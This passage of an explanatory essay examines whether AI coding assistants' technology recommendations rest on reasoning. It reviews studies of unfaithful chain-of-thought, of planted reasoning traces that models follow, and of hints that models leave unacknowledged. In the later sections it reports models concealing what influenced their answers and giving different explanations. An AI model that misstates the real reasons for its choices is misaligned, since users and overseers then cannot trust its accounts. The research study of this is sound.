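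However, the effect in their model can be extremely small. The model exactly reproduces its training frequencies, so on average no option gains or loses share, and concentration increases only through chance variation in finite samples. Suppose people choose Python 60% of the time and Rust 40%, and each round adds 1,000 choices by people and 1,000 by the model. Concentration starts at 0.52 and levels off at about 0.5203. Options can disappear through this chance variation if samples are small or people contribute almost no new data. This is more likely for an obscure library than for Rust.

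A stronger loop needs a model that exaggerates what it has learned. If a fraction α of the new training code comes from the model, then

Python's new share = (1 − α) × people's share + α × the model's share

If α is one half, and people choose Python 60% of the time and the model 90%, Python's share of the new code is 75%. If the next model amplifies that figure in turn, the share will rise further. It could rise faster if people also begin to copy the model, or more slowly if developers filter model-written code out of the training text.

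The rerun with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shows that defaults can also move away from established tools. In the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 mostly picked the database library Prisma, but Fable 5 picked the less established Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once. Results from a few months of one company's models can't rule out a slower feedback loop between models' choices and later training data. Detecting one would require knowing how much of each new model's training text earlier models wrote and which tools they used in it.

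## Do the answers rest on reasoning?

Training may explain why a model tends to name Python, but the model could still take the facts of a project into account before it answers. If it does, its choice should depend on relevant facts and not on irrelevant ones, such as the order of the languages in the question. Its preference should also weaken when the user removes one of the reasons the model gave.

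That last test needs care, because there are often several reasons for a good choice. If a model recommends Rust for speed and memory safety, and the user then says speed doesn't matter, Rust may still be the best choice. The experimenter should therefore repeat the question many times and check whether the model recommends Rust less often.

A fluent justification doesn't show that a recommendation rests on reasoning. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg drew in 2020 between a plausible explanation, which satisfies people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can write a plausible case for almost any mainstream programming language. Because it generates text in order, if its answer starts with "Python" and the reasons follow, the written reasons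 can't have produced the choice. At best, the same internal computation produced both the choice and the reasons.

### Reasoning about the language before writing code

Twist and colleagues tested whether two of the models they studied, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder, would choose a different programming language if they reasoned about the choice first. The researchers repeated the five projects they consider a poor fit for Python, adding one of three instructions each time. The table shows for how many projects each model most often used the language it had ranked first when asked for advice.

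| Added instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Think step by step about which language to use and why | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
| Double-check the reasoning for the choice of language | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| List the best languages in order, then use the list | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 |

With the added instructions, the code matched the advice in 23 of 30 cases. Some changes were complete reversals. GPT-4o-mini had always written the trading platform in Python, but it always used C++ when it had to list the languages first. Python had been the most-used language in five of the ten original cases and in none of the 30 new ones. Rust, which no model had used in the original experiment, became GPT-4o-mini's most common choice for the parallel-task library.

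The match counts are only approximate, because the rankings come from the separate advice experiment and not from the list the model wrote just before the code. GPT-4o-mini had ranked C++ above Rust for the parallel-task library, so its use of Rust counts as a mismatch, even if the list in the same answer put Rust first. Qwen had ranked C# first for the graphical app but wrote it in Dart 81–90% of the time, though it had also ranked Flutter, a toolkit for writing apps in Dart, third. The figures without an added instruction come from the original batch of answers, and Qwen's choice for one project had already changed between batches for no clear reason. None of these problems could explain the reversal on the trading platform.

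### Knowledge or conformity?

These results may mean that the models had information that C++ suits low-latency trading but didn't use it by default. Twist and colleagues suggest that models lack a general representation, usable for both advice and code, of which technologies fit which requirements, though they don't claim to have identified a specific internal failure.

The other reading is that the models wrote code to match what they had just written. Once a model has written "C++ is best for this", C++ code becomes more likely, whether or not the judgement is sound. Both readings can be true, since the models may have used knowledge to produce the list and then written code to match it. The important question is whether the code would follow a bad list as readily as a good one.

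The ranking instruction can't be used to settle this because it told the models to use their list. The step-by-step instruction worked equally well without asking for a list, but it still had the model argue for a language before writing any code. The experiment also lacked a control that only mentioned the language, such as "You may use any coding language." That matters because any mention of the choice could suggest that the user cares about it and wants more than a quick sketch.

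In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how a model's own answers affect its later ones without it being asked to be consistent. Armstrong inserted Yes or No as the model's earlier answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Changing the inserted answer shifted the probability of a Yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of 22 open-weight models.

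Models' earlier answers affect their later ones, but the direction varies. In 15 of the 19 models with post-training, an earlier Yes made a later Yes less likely for more than half of the question pairs. This can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport has less reason to call it mainly a hobby. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of pairs where the first answer made the same second answer more likely rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told the model to act as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

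An influence that varies this much poorly explains why the code matched the advice in 23 of 30 cases. The comparison is loose, however, because a list of languages bears directly on which language to use, whereas Armstrong's questions were only related. When asked the second questions alone, the models were also at least 99% sure of about two thirds of their answers, which left little room for a shift.

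*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to conformity. The study used 50 requests, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century," each with an expected item, such as Einstein, that three open-weight reasoning models included in more than 99% of their answers. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving that item out into the text the models write before answering. Some reasons were absurd, such as that Einstein is human and the model hates humans, and others were more plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The table shows how often the models still included the item.

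| Model | After an absurd reason | After a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% |

If the effect of the reasons had depended on their merits, plausible reasons should have had more effect than absurd ones. In two of the three models they had less, perhaps because the absurd reasons were worded more forcefully ("I must avoid" instead of "I should avoid"). But the planted text was a decision to exclude something, not a ranking, and no fact about the task contradicted it. A bad ranking of programming languages would conflict with the project's requirements, which might make a model less likely to follow it.

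An experimenter could test this by supplying a false ranking. The model's own previous turn would rank languages for the trading platform with Ruby first and C++ last, and the user would then ask for the code without mentioning the ranking. A model that relies on its knowledge should still write C++ or point out the error, while a model that conforms would write Ruby. Another version should attribute the same ranking to the user, because Hao and colleagues found that models treated a planted reason as their own decision only when it was in their reasoning. In a third version, the model would first list the project's requirements without naming any language. If that alone moved the code from Python to C++, knowledge would be the better explanation, because the model would have had no recommendation to conform to.

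### What explanations leave out

Even when reasoning changes a model's choice, the explanation the user reads may omit what influenced that choice. Most tests of faithfulness plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that hints such as a suggested answer influenced the models in that study without appearing in their explanations. Young also reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

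Young's own experiment tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion, and 35.5% for hints about the model's own earlier answer. So a model that conforms to its earlier recommendation may be especially unlikely to acknowledge doing so. These rates depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart.

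The visible answer often includes less than the reasoning behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the same models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. But when the hint was a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it in both places 58.8% of the time.

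The size of that gap is uncertain because Young counted keywords. Reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens has more chances to contain one, and a word such as "professor" can appear in a sentence that dismisses the hint. Some of the wrong answers may also be mistakes the models would have made without the hint. But such a gap would matter for technical advice. After reading "our lead architect prefers Go", a model might discuss the architect's view in its reasoning, then recommend Go in the visible answer and cite only technical reasons.

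Asking the model directly doesn't reliably reveal the influence either. Hao and colleagues asked models why they had left out the expected item. The models acknowledged an absurd reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of answers and a plausible one in 14.2% to 70.9%. Otherwise, they typically gave a different explanation, such as wanting scientists from a range of fields.

The researchers describe this as concealment. Part of it could be a side effect of post-training, which discourages models from writing that they hate humans. The higher disclosure rates for plausible reasons are consistent with that explanation. The rates also seem to include answers that kept the item and so had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6% of answers after a plausible reason, so its disclosure rate of 35.3% could be as high as 63% among the answers that left it out.

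A model can also give the wrong reason when nobody has planted anything. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an automated agent find surprising behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to see what caused it. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, in all 30 responses, and described the show as "a big hit" in its reasoning. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

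Choosing two shows at random would include the famous one about four times in 30, so its fame had no visible effect when it was listed last, though fame may have offset a tendency to neglect the end of the list. This is one hand-picked example from a small model, but it shows why a model that picks Python from a list and cites its popularity might be responding to the order of the options.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B didn't help five other models predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour being explained. The researchers had selected surprising behaviour, much of it mistakes, so explanations of ordinary recommendations might be more useful.

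Faithfulness also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model can name the best programming language without any working, so the reasoning it writes first may not be what produced the answer. The model probably has to calculate to estimate whether a program's data will fit in a chip's memory, so its working is better evidence of how it got the result.

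### Stated and inferred priorities

A different approach is to compare a model's stated priorities with those inferred from its choices, as Yamin and colleagues did for medical decisions. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) did this with choices about drugs, public policy and software. In the software questions, the model had to choose which of two options would give a small team the best production-engineering results over five years. Each option had a low, medium or high rating for capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability, and neither was better on every attribute. The model gave its choice and named the most important attribute. The study tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, with and without extended reasoning.

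Freedman and Toni estimated each attribute's weight with a logistic regression. Leaving out a constant for any general preference for option A, the formula is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_f β_f d_f))

where β_f is the weight of attribute f and d_f is A's rating minus B's, with low, medium and high counted as −1, 0 and 1. The product β_f × d_f is the attribute's contribution to the choice. Here is an example with invented numbers:

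| Attribute | Weight | A's rating minus B's | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.8 | +2 | +1.6 |
| Reliability | 1.2 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Maintainability | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Ease of adoption | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | +1.1 |

The formula gives A a 75% chance. Capability contributed the most, so it is the inferred main reason. If the model's stated reason is "reliability", Freedman and Toni count a mismatch, although reliability has the highest weight and the answer could reasonably refer to that weight.

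The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named matched the inferred main reason in only 61.0% of answers. For software, the figures were 80.0% and 55.9%. The software result is the closest evidence here on technical advice, although the options were abstract ratings rather than real tools.

The 61.0% match rate understates how well the models' reasons fit their actual choices. Freedman and Toni compared the named attribute with the main reason for the choice the formula predicted. When the prediction was wrong, an attribute that supported the model's actual choice could not match. If the models always named an attribute that supported their choice, the match rate was about 76% overall and 70% for software in the cases where the prediction was right.

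But guessing would also score well. With ratings drawn evenly, a model that picked at random among the attributes on which its chosen option was better would match about 60% of the time, because there are often only one or two such attributes. The attributes the models name therefore seem to provide some information about what drove their choices, but not much more than the options themselves do.

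Extended reasoning raised the match rate for three of the four model families on all three subjects. On the software questions, GPT-5-mini's match rate rose from 61.7% to 77.2%. Ministral's match rate fell on every subject, but its reasoning version is a separately trained model.

The study also tested the effects of irrelevant facts and of removing stated reasons. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of answers. This was an easy test because these attributes clearly don't matter to a patient. Changing the order of a list or mentioning what most people use would be a harder test.

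Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred reasons differed and deleted one or the other from the question. The inferred reason usually mattered more. Deleting it changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while deleting the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. The stated reason may have mattered very little, because across the study two answers to repeated or reordered versions of the same problem already disagreed about 27% of the time.

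*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports results more favourable to the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned new preferences through further training on examples of choices. Their reports of how much weight they gave each factor then correlated with the actual weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Because the preferences were new, general knowledge of what people usually want can't explain the match, and further training on accurate reports improved it. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights.

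*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) builds on this kind of experiment and defines faithfulness as the correlation between reported and actual weights. It separately measures how well the model's choices follow the preferences training was meant to instil. A model can fail to learn the intended preferences and still describe its actual ones accurately.

A model may have no special access to its own reasons. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did when trained on the same data. The researchers note that an earlier study of the same two models did find such an advantage in a narrower test with planted hints, so the question remains open.

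### People rationalise too

One reply is that people also invent reasons after the fact. A senior engineer may recommend Go because she likes it and think of the technical arguments later. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) offers limited support for the comparison. It had models and human experts assess how well people with neurodevelopmental disorders functioned and decide whether they needed long-term assistance. Experts who professed more intellectual humility didn't make decisions that fitted their assessments any better, and neither did models. But this finding concerns consistency and doesn't show whether anyone's explanations were faithful.

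Developers rarely know whether a colleague's explanation is faithful. They go by the colleague's record and by whether the arguments hold up, and they can do the same with a model. For example, Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors whether or not that fact influenced the model's recommendation. A sound recommendation can also come with an unfaithful explanation. A model might choose C++ for a trading platform because it came first in a list, then cite its speed. The developer still gets a suitable language, but would be wrong to infer from the explanation that the model will look for speed next time, when the list may start with Python.
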